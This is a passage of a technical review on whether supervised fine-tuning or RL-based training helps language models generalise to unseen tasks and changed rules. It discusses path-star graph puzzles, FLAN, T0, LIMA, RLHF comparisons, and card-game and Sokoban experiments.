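In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between learner and expert did not grow as the task got longer. Their simplified language experiments gave broadly the same result, though they call it "more nuanced". Shen and colleagues cite this work to support the claim that errors grow faster than length, but its main result shows conditions under which they do not.

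Teacher forcing can also teach recovery directly, because the "correct text" in a demonstration may include a false start and its correction. A model trained on such examples learns to predict the correction from a prefix that contains the mistake. The claim that SFT cannot teach recovery therefore applies, at most, to data in which every step is right.

### A task that teacher forcing can fail to teach

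Bachmann and Nagarajan raise the possibility that teacher forcing does not teach a model to predict well even from correct prefixes. This is separate from the earlier question of what happens when a model that has learned to do so writes the prefix itself. Their example is a puzzle on a path-star graph, in which several separate paths of equal length lead out from one central point.

Suppose point 5 is the centre of a graph with two paths, 5→12→3→9 and 5→7→20→14. The prompt lists the connections in random order:

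3→9, 5→7, 12→3, 20→14, 5→12, 7→20

It then gives the start, 5, and the goal, 9. The correct response is 5, 12, 3, 9. A person can solve the puzzle by working backwards. The only connection to 9 comes from 3, and the only connection to 3 comes from 12, so the first move from 5 must be to 12.

Teacher forcing makes most of the response much easier than that. When the model has to predict 3, its input already contains the correct 12, so it can look for the connection that starts at 12 and copy the other end. It can predict 9 the same way, without ever working backwards from the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

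The trick fails on the first move, because both 12 and 7 follow 5. To choose between them, the model has to do the whole backward search internally before it writes 12. The later tokens could have helped it learn the search one step at a time, but once the trick predicts them, their loss is close to zero and they produce almost no gradient. The model then has to learn the search from the first move alone. This is hard because a search with even one wrong step gives the wrong answer on most graphs, so a partly correct method barely reduces the loss. If each of *l* steps could use any of *C* operations, the model may have to try up to *C*<sup>*l*</sup> combinations.

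Bachmann and Nagarajan tested this with small transformers trained from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. They trained the models on 200,000 graphs until they got every training example right. On new graphs of the same shape, the models chose the correct path about as often as they would by guessing at random, which is one time in five for a graph with five paths.

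Further tests supported their explanation. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first move, the models almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Models trained to write the path backwards from the goal learned the task easily. The researchers also replaced the correct tokens in the input with a meaningless symbol, so that the models could not use the trick. Most models then failed to learn even the training examples, but some solved the easier graphs, including the first move.

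The model goes wrong on its first real choice, when its prefix is still correct, so this failure is not exposure bias. Backtracking software cannot extract a plan that the model never learned.

### What makes the puzzle hard

Later experiments confirmed the failure and clarified the trick's role in it. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, trained models to predict only the first move, so they could not use the trick. They still did no better than chance. The first move alone therefore gives a model too little information to learn from, and the trick does its harm indirectly, by removing the help that the later tokens could have given.

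The form of the prompt mattered too. When Frydenlund kept the connections of each path together and put the question before the graph, small models solved the task in every trial. These were decoder-only models, the usual type for chatbots, in which each position can use only earlier positions. When the connections are shuffled, such a model has to piece the paths together under that restriction. Models in which every position can use every other one did better. With more layers and several questions about each graph, they solved the shuffled version in at least 91% of trials.

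Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, then got decoder-only models to learn the shuffled puzzle with teacher forcing. Several small changes worked, at least on small graphs, including naming a random point on the correct path instead of its end, and mixing graphs of different sizes. Both give the model shorter searches to practise on, which the original task does not provide. The trick was still available, so its presence alone does not prevent learning.

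Another experiment suggested that planning is not the main difficulty. Frydenlund asked models to write down the first and last points of every path, in sorted order, before giving the answer. The models could find the first points, the last points and the right order, but they usually failed to match a first point with the end of its path, which requires following connections but making no choices. They solved the task in 4 of 80 trials. All of the successful methods stopped working as the graphs got larger.

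Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) kept the teacher-forcing loss but changed the training data. In *Looking beyond the next token*, they copied a few later points of the path into the text, between special markers, before the first move. On graphs with 2, 5 and 20 short paths, accuracy rose from 50%, 20% and 5% respectively to 100%, even when the model didn't write any later points before answering. On a graph with two longer paths, accuracy stayed near chance when the model answered directly, but reached 91% when it first wrote its own intermediate goal.

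Training a model to predict several tokens ahead can also help. *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large solved the puzzle this way. However, *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that two such methods failed on a graph with five paths of length five, whereas a model trained to predict the order in which tokens would appear reached perfect accuracy.

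Nagarajan later helped find a setting where ordinary next-token training succeeds. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues had models memorise one very large path-star graph instead of reading a new graph in each prompt. After learning all the individual connections and some complete paths, the models could find paths to goals that no complete training path had reached. Their internal representations reflected distances across the whole graph, which makes the first move much easier to choose.

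Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect the same problem affects richer tasks, such as writing a story whose ending depends on an early detail. Frydenlund doubts it, because such small changes make the puzzle learnable. Neither tested the idea on stories. For SFT, the risk is clearest when demonstrations give an answer without the work behind it and the first token depends on a long calculation. If the demonstration includes a chain of thought that traces the path back from the goal, each step becomes a simple lookup, as in the reversed version the models learned easily.

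### The model's own prefixes and new prompts

Exposure bias concerns prefixes the model has written itself, while failure on an unseen task starts with a prompt that differs from the training prompts. Either can occur without the other. A model that learned one set of rules for a card game may apply them after the rules change and get the first token wrong, before it has written anything that could cause the error. Another model may make an error halfway through a familiar kind of calculation and never correct it.

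An unseen task can still make exposure bias worse. Suppose unfamiliar prompts raise the error rate from 0.001 to 0.005 per token. Over 1,000 tokens, a model that never recovers loses about 802 tokens instead of 368, and one that recovers at once loses 5 instead of 1. The new task may also make recovery harder, since the model has seen fewer examples of how to continue from such text. Harder versions of a task add to the risk if they need longer responses.

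Theoretical results support the same conclusion. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) bounds a student model's exposure bias, but only if the teacher's text covers the prefixes that arise as the student's behaviour replaces the teacher's. The training data may not cover those prefixes on a new task. Foster and colleagues use a related quantity, recoverability, which is the most harm a single wrong action can do if the expert takes over afterwards. That harm is small when the next sentence can correct a wrong word, but it can be large in an agentic setting, where the wrong action might be deleting a file that has no backup.

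There is little direct evidence that exposure bias causes models' failures. According to *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026), Wang and Sennrich (2020) linked exposure bias to hallucination and to poor results on unfamiliar subject matter in machine translation. Arora and colleagues considered this work and Schmidt's, and concluded that neither directly showed that exposure bias causes the failures.

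One way to separate the two causes is to give a model prompts from an unseen task and compare its next-token predictions after correct prefixes with its predictions after prefixes it generated itself. If the predictions are poor after both, the model has not learned the task, and recovering better from its own mistakes would not be enough. If they are good only after correct prefixes, exposure bias is the more likely cause, provided that the correct prefix does not give the answer away, as it does in the path-star puzzle for every move after the first.

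## Did the first fine-tuned models handle tasks they had not seen?

SFT did well in the first large tests on unseen tasks, in 2021. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) introduced FLAN, a model built by Google researchers. A month later, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021) introduced T0, built by a large collaboration. Both teams rewrote existing research datasets as plain instructions and trained on them with ordinary teacher forcing, without RL. Researchers call this instruction tuning.

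### Holding out a whole kind of task

Wei and colleagues sorted 62 public datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (deciding whether one statement follows from another). For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that turned examples into instructions, such as a request to translate a sentence into French.

The FLAN model tested on inference was trained only on the other task clusters. The paraphrase datasets were also removed, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is too similar to inference. A separate model was trained for each of the other clusters tested. This is stricter than holding out a single dataset, since a model trained on one inference dataset has already learned the task before it is tested on another.

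FLAN started from LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters. With no solved examples in the prompt, it beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. For that count the researchers used whichever template had scored best on separate development data. Comparing FLAN with its own base model gives a clearer picture of what fine-tuning added:

| Held-out task | Base model, no solved examples | Base model, with solved examples | FLAN, instruction only |
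|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| Romanian to English | 9.7 | 37.5 | 36.8 |
| English to Romanian | 3.5 | 22.9 | 16.7 |
| Inference (ANLI, round 1) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |

The translation scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale up to 100. The inference scores are percentages of correct answers, and random guessing would score 33.3. The base model's prompts were written for GPT-3, so its scores may be somewhat low.

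For translation into English, a few solved examples in the prompt helped LaMDA-PT about as much as fine-tuning on other tasks did. The model could already translate, and fine-tuning taught it to do so when asked. On natural language inference, solved examples did not help the base model, but fine-tuning on other tasks raised its accuracy by eight points. Its accuracy was still about ten points below that of a model trained on the task itself.

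FLAN gained little on tasks that amount to finishing a sentence. It beat its base model on only three of seven tests of commonsense reasoning and identifying what a pronoun refers to. Wei and colleagues point out that these tests are already framed as next-word prediction, so an instruction adds almost nothing.

Webson and colleagues held out four kinds of task from the training of T0, a model with 11 billion parameters, and tested that same model on all four. It matched or beat GPT-3, which was 16 times larger, on 9 of 11 datasets. At least one version of T0 also beat a set of Google baseline models on 13 of 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of unusual tests that includes logic puzzles and common misconceptions.

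The comparison with GPT-3 depends on the wording of the prompts. T0's score on each dataset is the median over many prompts, while each of GPT-3's published scores comes from one. When Webson and colleagues tested GPT-3 on an inference dataset with ten prompts, it scored 58.8% with the published prompt, but its median with the other nine was 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Wording also affected T0. Its median on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest ending to a passage, rose from 34% to 58% when the researchers removed the instructions. A model may therefore score poorly on an unseen task it can do because the prompt is awkward.

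The definition of an unseen task is also partly a matter of judgement. Webson and colleagues grouped datasets by format rather than by skill, because many datasets require skills such as common sense. A held-out task could therefore share skills with the training tasks. Most of the tests also had short answers that a program could mark, so they provide little evidence about long responses.

### What breadth and size changed

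Wei and colleagues held out three clusters of tasks and trained models on one to seven of the others. Average performance on the held-out clusters rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, and it had not levelled off at seven. They added the clusters in a fixed order, so the experiment does not show which ones helped most.

T0 showed a similar pattern. When Webson and colleagues increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 and then to 55, its median score rose at both steps on all five datasets that were still held out. Training with an average of 5.7 differently worded prompts per dataset, instead of one, also raised the median score on 8 of 11 held-out datasets.

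FLAN did better on held-out tasks because its training data included instructions. Wei and colleagues trained one version of the model on only inputs and outputs, and another with only the names of the task and dataset before each input. Both did much worse than the version trained on full instructions. Training on many tasks was therefore not enough, and the model also had to learn how an instruction relates to the task it describes.

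The two teams got different results with small models. In Google's experiments, instruction tuning improved performance on held-out tasks for models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but harmed it for models with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning roughly 40 tasks used up the smaller models' capacity. Webson and colleagues found gains in a model with only 3 billion parameters.

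They offer two possible reasons. T0 was fine-tuned from T5, which has one part that reads the prompt and another that writes the answer, and which was pretrained mostly to fill in missing words. T0's prompts also varied more in length and creativity. Neither team tested these explanations, but T0's result rules out a general minimum size of 8 billion parameters.

### InstructGPT on code and other languages

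Ouyang and colleagues reported less formal evidence from InstructGPT in 2022. They found that it could answer questions about code and follow instructions in languages other than English, although both made up a very small part of its fine-tuning data. It often replied in English to requests in other languages, and its answer about code in their published example was not quite correct.

The researchers did not measure how often the model succeeded. It had also been through RLHF, and GPT-3 could already do some of the same things with careful prompting, so we cannot tell from these examples how much SFT contributed.

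### LIMA and the claim that SFT teaches format

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), a team led from Meta, asked how little fine-tuning a strong base model needs. They trained the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's base model, on exactly 1,000 prompt-response pairs, without RL. They took 750 pairs from sources such as the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and the how-to site wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted the other 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The prompts covered many subjects, while the responses kept to the style of a helpful assistant.

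People then compared LIMA's responses with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They preferred GPT-4's response in the other 57% of its comparisons with LIMA. LIMA also did better than a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset.

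Zhou and colleagues draw a broad conclusion, which they call the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment training teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small dataset should be enough, and SFT should carry over to any task the base model can already do.

The LIMA paper directly tested its model on only 20 prompts whose format resembled nothing in the training data, such as a request for stand-up comedy. The model failed on 4 of them, passed on 7 and did excellently on 9. It also failed on 6 of 50 randomly sampled prompts, most of which had familiar formats. The paper describes the two results as similar, but 4 failures in 20 are compatible with a true failure rate between about 6% and 44%.

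LIMA could also hold a conversation of several turns, although its training data contained no dialogues. Adding 30 dialogues improved this greatly, which fits the idea that a few examples can bring out an existing ability. Refusal of harmful requests generalised less well. With only 13 training examples about such requests, LIMA responded safely to 6 of 10 malicious prompts, and it was more likely to fail when the bad intent was implicit.

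Further experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model tested what makes a small dataset effective. Training on 2,000 varied Stack Exchange questions gave better responses than training on 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts all have much the same form. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the score by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding more examples without more variety improved the responses little. FLAN and T0 had already shown the value of variety with far larger datasets.

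LIMA is good evidence that a small dataset can make a capable model useful, but it does not show that SFT can teach only format. People who prefer one reply to another may be responding to its style, and training on 1,000 examples is a poor test of whether a million could teach new skills. Developers have since moved towards much larger datasets. The smaller DeepSeek-R1 models learned long chains of thought through SFT alone. That is hard to describe as a change of format unless the base models could already reason that way.

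### Comparing SFT with RLHF directly

FLAN, T0 and LIMA showed that SFT could carry over to new tasks, but none of these projects applied RL to the same model to see whether it would carry over better. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) did so in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, published at a conference in 2024. They compared three methods, mainly on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA:

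- SFT on demonstrations.
- Best-of-N sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 responses and a reward model picks the best. This leaves the SFT model's weights unchanged.
- RLHF, starting from the SFT model and using the same reward model, with a KL penalty like InstructGPT's.

For summarisation, the SFT data were about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, and the reward model learned from about 64,000 human comparisons. The shifted test used news articles. For instruction following, the researchers ran two shifted tests on existing models from the AlpacaFarm project. AlpacaEval mixes prompts from other datasets, while each prompt in Sequential Instructions asks for several connected steps, for example to summarise the history of the Cold War, explain its outcome and discuss its significance today.

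GPT-4 judged each response against a reference answer, which gave every model a win rate. The generalisation gap is the fall in that rate:

$$\text{gap}=\text{win rate on the original test}-\text{win rate on the shifted test}$$

A model can have a lower win rate on the shifted test without having a larger gap, and this happened in two of the three comparisons:

| Training task | Shifted test | Quality on the shifted test | Drop from the original test |
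|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | News articles | RLHF better | Similar |
| Following instructions | AlpacaEval | RLHF better | Similar |
| Following instructions | Sequential Instructions | RLHF better | Much larger for SFT |

SFT did worse than RLHF on the news articles and AlpacaEval mainly because it was already worse on the original test. Its performance dropped clearly more than RLHF's only on Sequential Instructions. This study therefore supports the claim that RLHF gives better responses on unfamiliar inputs more strongly than the claim that SFT deteriorates faster.

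Equal gaps can be read in two ways, as points lost or as the share of wins lost. If RLHF's win rate falls from 50% to 30% and SFT's from 35% to 15%, both lose 20 points, but RLHF loses 40% of its wins and SFT loses 57%. Kirk and colleagues also compared the models head to head, and RLHF's win rate over SFT was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on the original instructions. They took this as a sign that RLHF generalised slightly better there, although the gaps were the same.

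The researchers repeated the summarisation experiment with OPT, an older family of models, at five sizes. They trained on short posts and tested on long ones, and made similar splits by sentiment and by Reddit forum. At the largest size, 6.7 billion parameters, best-of-N again came first, then RLHF, then SFT. The gap shrank as the models grew, more clearly for RLHF than for SFT.

The choice of judge may have affected the summarisation result. In a check on 25 news articles, GPT-4 gave the RLHF summaries a win rate of 24% and the SFT summaries 8%, while human labellers gave both 30%. The sample is too small to overturn the main finding, but it leaves some doubt about how much of an advantage people would see in RLHF's summaries of news articles.

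### What the reward model contributed

Best-of-N sampling helps to explain the advantage. On summarisation, it beat RLHF on both the Reddit posts and the news articles, so the SFT model could already write better summaries than it usually did, and its weakness was partly in choosing among them.

The reward model still worked well on news summaries. It matched human preferences 71.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% on Reddit summaries, and people also agreed less with each other about the news summaries. Kirk and colleagues concluded that the SFT model that wrote the candidates caused nearly all of best-of-N's drop on news.

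On instruction following, RLHF beat best-of-N on every test. The researchers did not investigate why the ranking changed, so the study does not show how much of RLHF's benefit comes from having a reward model and how much from training on the model's own responses.

### What RLHF costs in variety

RLHF made summaries of the same post much more alike, but the wording still varied from one post to the next. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs and scored how much they varied in wording, content and logic. For the largest OPT model, the wording score for summaries of the same post was 0.79 after SFT and 0.07 after RLHF. Across different posts, both the SFT and RLHF versions scored 0.87.

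With LLaMA, variety again fell much more among outputs for a single input than across different inputs. Some measures showed slightly less variety across inputs, which suggests that the model tends slightly towards the same kind of text whatever the prompt. The logic measure showed no meaningful difference.

This result is unsurprising because RLHF rewards a model for concentrating on responses that score well, while the SFT loss makes it spread its probability more widely. Kirk and colleagues found that raising the KL penalty reduced both quality and variety, although a stronger penalty might be expected to preserve the SFT model's variety.

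These findings come from summarisation. Early tests on instruction following showed no meaningful difference, possibly because the measures suit short texts. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in next-token predictions from variety in complete outputs, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. A loss of variety on one measure may therefore not show up on another.

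Variety matters much more for writing stories or generating test cases than for giving one reliable answer. In the slides for their conference talk, Kirk and colleagues said that neither RLHF nor SFT is always the better choice.

### How both findings can hold

The 2021 studies compared SFT with no fine-tuning, while Kirk and colleagues compared it with SFT followed by RLHF. SFT can improve a base model on unseen tasks, and RLHF can then improve it further, as happened with InstructGPT on ordinary customer prompts.

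RLHF also used more information than SFT. In the summarisation experiment, the SFT model learned only from demonstrations, while the RLHF model also learned from 64,000 human comparisons. In the instruction experiment, the demonstrations came from DaVinci003, so even the SFT model was imitating a model trained with RLHF.

Training a model on its own responses may also prepare it for unfamiliar situations. Kirk and colleagues mention research on control tasks, where methods that train on situations outside the demonstrations often generalise better than behaviour cloning. They did not test this explanation on their language models.

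Theory also does not yet show whether SFT or RLHF generalises better. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on RLHF's generalisation error that halves when the number of training examples quadruples. The proof assumes a linear reward model and training data that covers the relevant features, and it does not show that SFT's error is larger.

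None of these studies varied both the breadth of the demonstrations and the training method. SFT did worst on Sequential Instructions, and the results from FLAN and T0 suggest that adding varied multi-step tasks to its training data would help, but it is unknown whether this would close the gap with RLHF. The shifted tests also kept the rules of each task the same, whereas Chu and colleagues changed the rules in their 2025 tests.

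## Why does fine-tuning fail when the rules of a task change?

The best-known evidence against SFT comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model on a task under one rule, then tested it under another rule stated in the prompt. More SFT made the model worse under the new rule, while RL made it somewhat better. Later experiments with the paper's card game traced much of SFT's failure to training prompts that never changed.

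### A card game and a set of street directions

In the card game, the model gets four playing cards and has to write an equation that equals 24, using each card's value exactly once. In training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of these cards.

The navigation task uses real street routes in New York. The model reads a list of directions, such as "First, turn right to face north", and chooses one action at a time. In training it had to name a compass direction, so the correct action for this example was to turn north. In the test it could choose only left, right, slightly left or slightly right, so the correct action was to turn right. Because the directions contain both "right" and "north", the new rule requires little extra spatial skill, and the model mainly has to notice which actions the prompt allows.

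Chu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an 11-billion-parameter Meta model that accepts text and images. They first trained it with SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each. In RL, a program scored the responses. The model could try each hand of cards up to five times, and its input included the program's verdicts on its earlier tries.

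| Test under the new rule | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown in an image | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with street images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card scores are the share of hands that the model solved in at least one of its tries, and the navigation scores are the share of steps it got right. The scoring may exaggerate the fall in the navigation score from 80.8% to 1.3%. The routes printed in the paper all begin with a turn, and a route ends when the model uses up its two tries at a step. A model that keeps giving compass directions would therefore fail at the first step and never reach the steps where it only has to walk forward, which are the same under both rules.

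RL's advantage in the card game was small. After RL, the model still failed on 85% of hands under the new rule. The gain from RL grew with the number of tries per hand, from about 0.5 percentage points with one try to 3 points with five and 6 points with ten. The test was hard partly because counting a king as 13 is a new rule and also forces the model to calculate with numbers above 10, which never came up in training.

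Chu and colleagues also ran tests in which the rules stayed the same but what the model saw changed. They trained it on black cards and tested it on red ones. Accuracy fell from 23.6% to 13.7% with more SFT and rose to 41.2% with RL. When they moved the navigation task from New York to cities around the world, the share of routes completed fell from 16.7% to 11.1% with SFT and rose to 77.8% with RL. The card result is harder to interpret, because the model trained with SFT learned the image version badly even under the original rule. In ten further SFT runs with different settings, accuracy never got much above 30%.

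The researchers compared SFT alone with SFT followed by RL. When they applied RL directly to the base model, every run failed. The model wrote long, rambling responses, including a Python program for solving the puzzle, and the scoring program could not find an answer in them to reward. RL also failed when it started from a checkpoint that had been through too much SFT. That checkpoint got fewer than 1% of navigation steps right under the new rule, and RL did not restore the ability.

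### One hand under both rules

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, give a hand that shows what the new rule requires. The cards are an ace, a 3, a king and a 6, and the ace counts as 1. Under the training rule, the king is 10 and a correct answer is

$$(10\times 3)-(6\div 1)=24$$

Under the new rule, the king is 13 and a correct answer is

$$(6\times(13-1))\div 3=24$$

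A model that ignores the new rule lists the card values as 1, 3, 10 and 6 and gives the old equation. Its arithmetic is correct, but the answer is wrong because no card is worth 10 under the new rule. A model that reads the king as 13 but reuses the old pattern gets 13 × 3 − 6 = 33. The success rate counts both as failures, although only the first model ignored the new rule.

Chu and colleagues give a similar example from the navigation task. The directions were to turn right to face northwest, and the prompt listed left and right among the allowed actions. But the model gave its action as turning northwest, as it would have done in training.

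Jin and colleagues repeated the experiments and tested many checkpoints. With the same Llama model, accuracy under the new card values rose early in SFT, peaked at checkpoint 140 and then declined, while accuracy under the training rule kept improving. RL recovered part of the lost accuracy when it started from some of the later checkpoints, but it generally did not beat the early peak. Chu and colleagues had compared RL with SFT only after the decline had begun.

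Stopping early is not much of a solution, however. In a run with Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, accuracy under the new rule fell from about 20% at checkpoint 100 to 13% at checkpoint 1,600, while accuracy under the training rule rose from 20% to 68%. Stopping at checkpoint 100 would have left a model that was poor at both. The decline also doesn't show up in the training loss, so a developer would need examples of the new rule to find where accuracy on it peaks. Jin and colleagues tested on only 234 hands, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

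### Models that keep playing the old game

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) asked whether these models had lost the ability to do the task or no longer used the instructions. They tested the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. In Sokoban, the training commands were up, down, left and right. The test prompts replaced them with numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols, for example 1 for up and 2 for down.

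Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on correct answers without any reasoning, and reproduced the failure. Success under changed instructions usually rose briefly and then fell to nearly zero. In the original card test, contradictory prompts might have contributed to the failure. The example prompts Chu and colleagues published for the new rule give the king's value as 13 in the task description but 10 in the output description. Lin and colleagues' template states the same rule in both places, and SFT still failed.

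They then measured how often responses were valid, whether or not they solved the puzzle. In Sokoban with numbered commands, a response was valid if it used one of the four numbers. In the card game, it had to give the face cards their new values and contain a legal equation. Most of the models began with high validity but lost it quickly during SFT, so they had been able to follow the changed instructions before training.

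To find out what the models were doing instead, Lin and colleagues built "fake environments", in which the prompt described the new rule but the program scored responses by the training rule. A model still following the training rule would succeed in these environments, while one that had lost the ability to play would fail.

| Model and task | Training rule | New rule | New rule in the prompt, old rule in the scoring |
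|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sokoban | 98% | 0% | 93% |
| Llama, Sokoban | 92% | 0% | 90% |
| Llama, cards | 71% | 0% | 68% |
| Qwen, cards | 61% | 23% | 1% |

The new rules were numbered commands in Sokoban and face cards worth 5 in the card game. In three of the four cases, the models ignored the change and kept following the old rule, playing almost as well as before. In the card game, however, Qwen almost never played by the old rule when the prompt stated a new one. It still solved far fewer hands than in training, so ignoring the new rule cannot explain the drop.

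Lin and colleagues call their explanation the frozen-prompt hypothesis, and it fits how the SFT loss works. If a king counts as 10 in every training prompt, a model that looks up the king's value in the prompt and a model that always writes 10 make the same predictions and have the same loss. Nothing in the training data favours the model that reads the rule. The model still has to read the hand of cards, because that changes from one example to the next.

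### Varying the instructions

Lin and colleagues addressed this failure by varying the rules in the training data, while keeping the loss and the training method the same. For each Sokoban example, they picked four random words to serve as commands and stated in the prompt what each one meant. For the card game, they used several sets of values, such as 8 for all face cards, or 7 for the jack, 8 for the queen and 9 for the king. A model could no longer predict the answer well without using the rule.

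They also tried demonstrations that included a chain of thought. To produce these, they trained a separate model, Qwen3-8B, on each task with RL, sampled 16 responses to every prompt and kept the correct ones. For comparison, they trained the two original models with RL after ten steps of SFT on these demonstrations. The table shows Llama's success in the card game.

| Training | Training rule | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12, 13 | A number from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
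|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 71% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| SFT, varied rules, answers only | 82% | 64% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| SFT, chain of thought | 96% | 91% | 86% | 80% | 18% |
| SFT, varied rules and chain of thought | 97% | 93% | 89% | 82% | 23% |
| RL after brief SFT | 92% | 87% | 76% | 65% | 37% |

Training on varied rules raised success from 0% to 64% when face cards counted as 5, a value they had in none of the training versions. But when face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, as in Chu and colleagues' test, success reached only 6%, and 7% for Qwen. In the card game, varied prompts fixed only the part of the failure that comes from ignoring the rule. They did not teach the models to calculate with larger numbers than they had met in training, which the test also required. Lin and colleagues' claim that varied prompts resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported is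 therefore only partly true for this game.

### Why harder versions also needed written reasoning

As in the path-star puzzle, a model trained on answers alone has to finish its search before it writes the first token of the equation. With a chain of thought, it can calculate that one combination gives 33 and then try another.

Training on chains of thought made a large difference in the card game, even with a fixed training prompt. Llama solved 80% of hands containing a number from 14 to 19, compared with 2% when it had learned from answers alone. It also solved 91% of hands with face cards worth 5, although they were worth 10 in every training prompt. A fixed prompt is therefore not enough to cause the failure. One possible reason is that a chain of thought often restates the card values before using them, so the model keeps reading the rule, but Lin and colleagues did not test this.

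In Sokoban, a chain of thought did not protect the model so well against new commands. These are Qwen's results:

| Training | Training commands | Numbers as commands | Arbitrary symbols | Two boxes | Two boxes, larger grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 0% | 35% | 19% |
| SFT, varied commands, answers only | 91% | 89% | 84% | 33% | 9% |
| SFT, chain of thought | 100% | 80% | 22% | 57% | 28% |
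| SFT, varied commands and chain of thought | 100% | 98% | 100% | 58% | 40% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 69% | 55% | 36% | 10% |

Varied commands solved the problem of renamed actions but did not help with harder puzzles, and they lowered success on the larger grid with two boxes. The chain of thought helped with the harder puzzles, and combining the two gave the best results on every test in the table. Even so, the model failed on 60% of the hardest puzzles, although it solved every puzzle of the kind it had trained on.

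Lin and colleagues also tried penalising changes to the model's weights to keep it close to its starting point. With the strongest penalty, Llama's success with arbitrary symbols rose from 0% to 67%, but its success with the ordinary commands fell from 92% to 77%. Training on varied commands raised success with the symbols further, with a smaller drop on the ordinary commands.

### How far the reply answers the original result

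Chu and colleagues tested whether their data was to blame by running SFT on card-game examples that included wrong attempts and the program's verdicts on them. Performance under the new rule still declined, so they concluded that memorisation comes from the nature of SFT and not from its data. But only the attempts were more varied. The face cards still counted as 10, so the model could still fit the examples without using the stated rule. Lin and colleagues varied the rule itself and got the opposite result with ordinary SFT, which is strong evidence against Chu and colleagues' general conclusion.

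The frozen prompt does not fully explain SFT's failure. In the original study, RL also trained under a single rule, with equally narrow prompts and short answers, yet it improved performance under the other rule. Chu and colleagues' result is therefore still a reason for caution about SFT on this kind of data, which is common when a company fine-tunes a model for one job with one prompt template.

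Lin and colleagues' comparison of SFT with RL is less decisive than it appears from the scores. The demonstrations with a chain of thought came from a model that had itself been trained with RL on the same tasks, so the best SFT results depended on earlier RL training. Some of the RL runs also went badly. Llama reached only 43% on ordinary Sokoban after RL, so its poor results on the harder versions are little evidence of how well RL generalises. In the five-card game, Llama did better with RL than with any kind of SFT. Lin and colleagues also reported whichever checkpoint had the best average across the tests, including those with changed rules, and a developer who doesn't know the new rule in advance can't choose a checkpoint that way.

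The remedy has the same difficulty, because Lin and colleagues chose to vary the commands and card values knowing that these would change. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, had already shown that generalisation depends heavily on the amount and kind of variety in the training data. They trained small transformers from scratch to follow rules that replace one string of letters with another, always with a million examples in total. Models trained on fewer than 300 different rules could never apply a new one, however many examples of each rule they had seen. Models trained on 1,000 or more always could, even with only a handful of examples per rule. The ability to apply new rules appeared abruptly at around 400 training rules.

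Training on many rules was not enough if the rules were all alike. When the training rules involved only strings with a strict pattern, such as each letter repeated several times, accuracy on less regular strings was zero. Models trained on a mix of three kinds of pattern had some success on strings that followed none of them. This suggests that developers don't have to predict the exact change, but they do have to cover enough different kinds of change. That is easy for card values but harder for an assistant that talks to the public, because it may get instructions that differ from its training data in ways its developers didn't anticipate.

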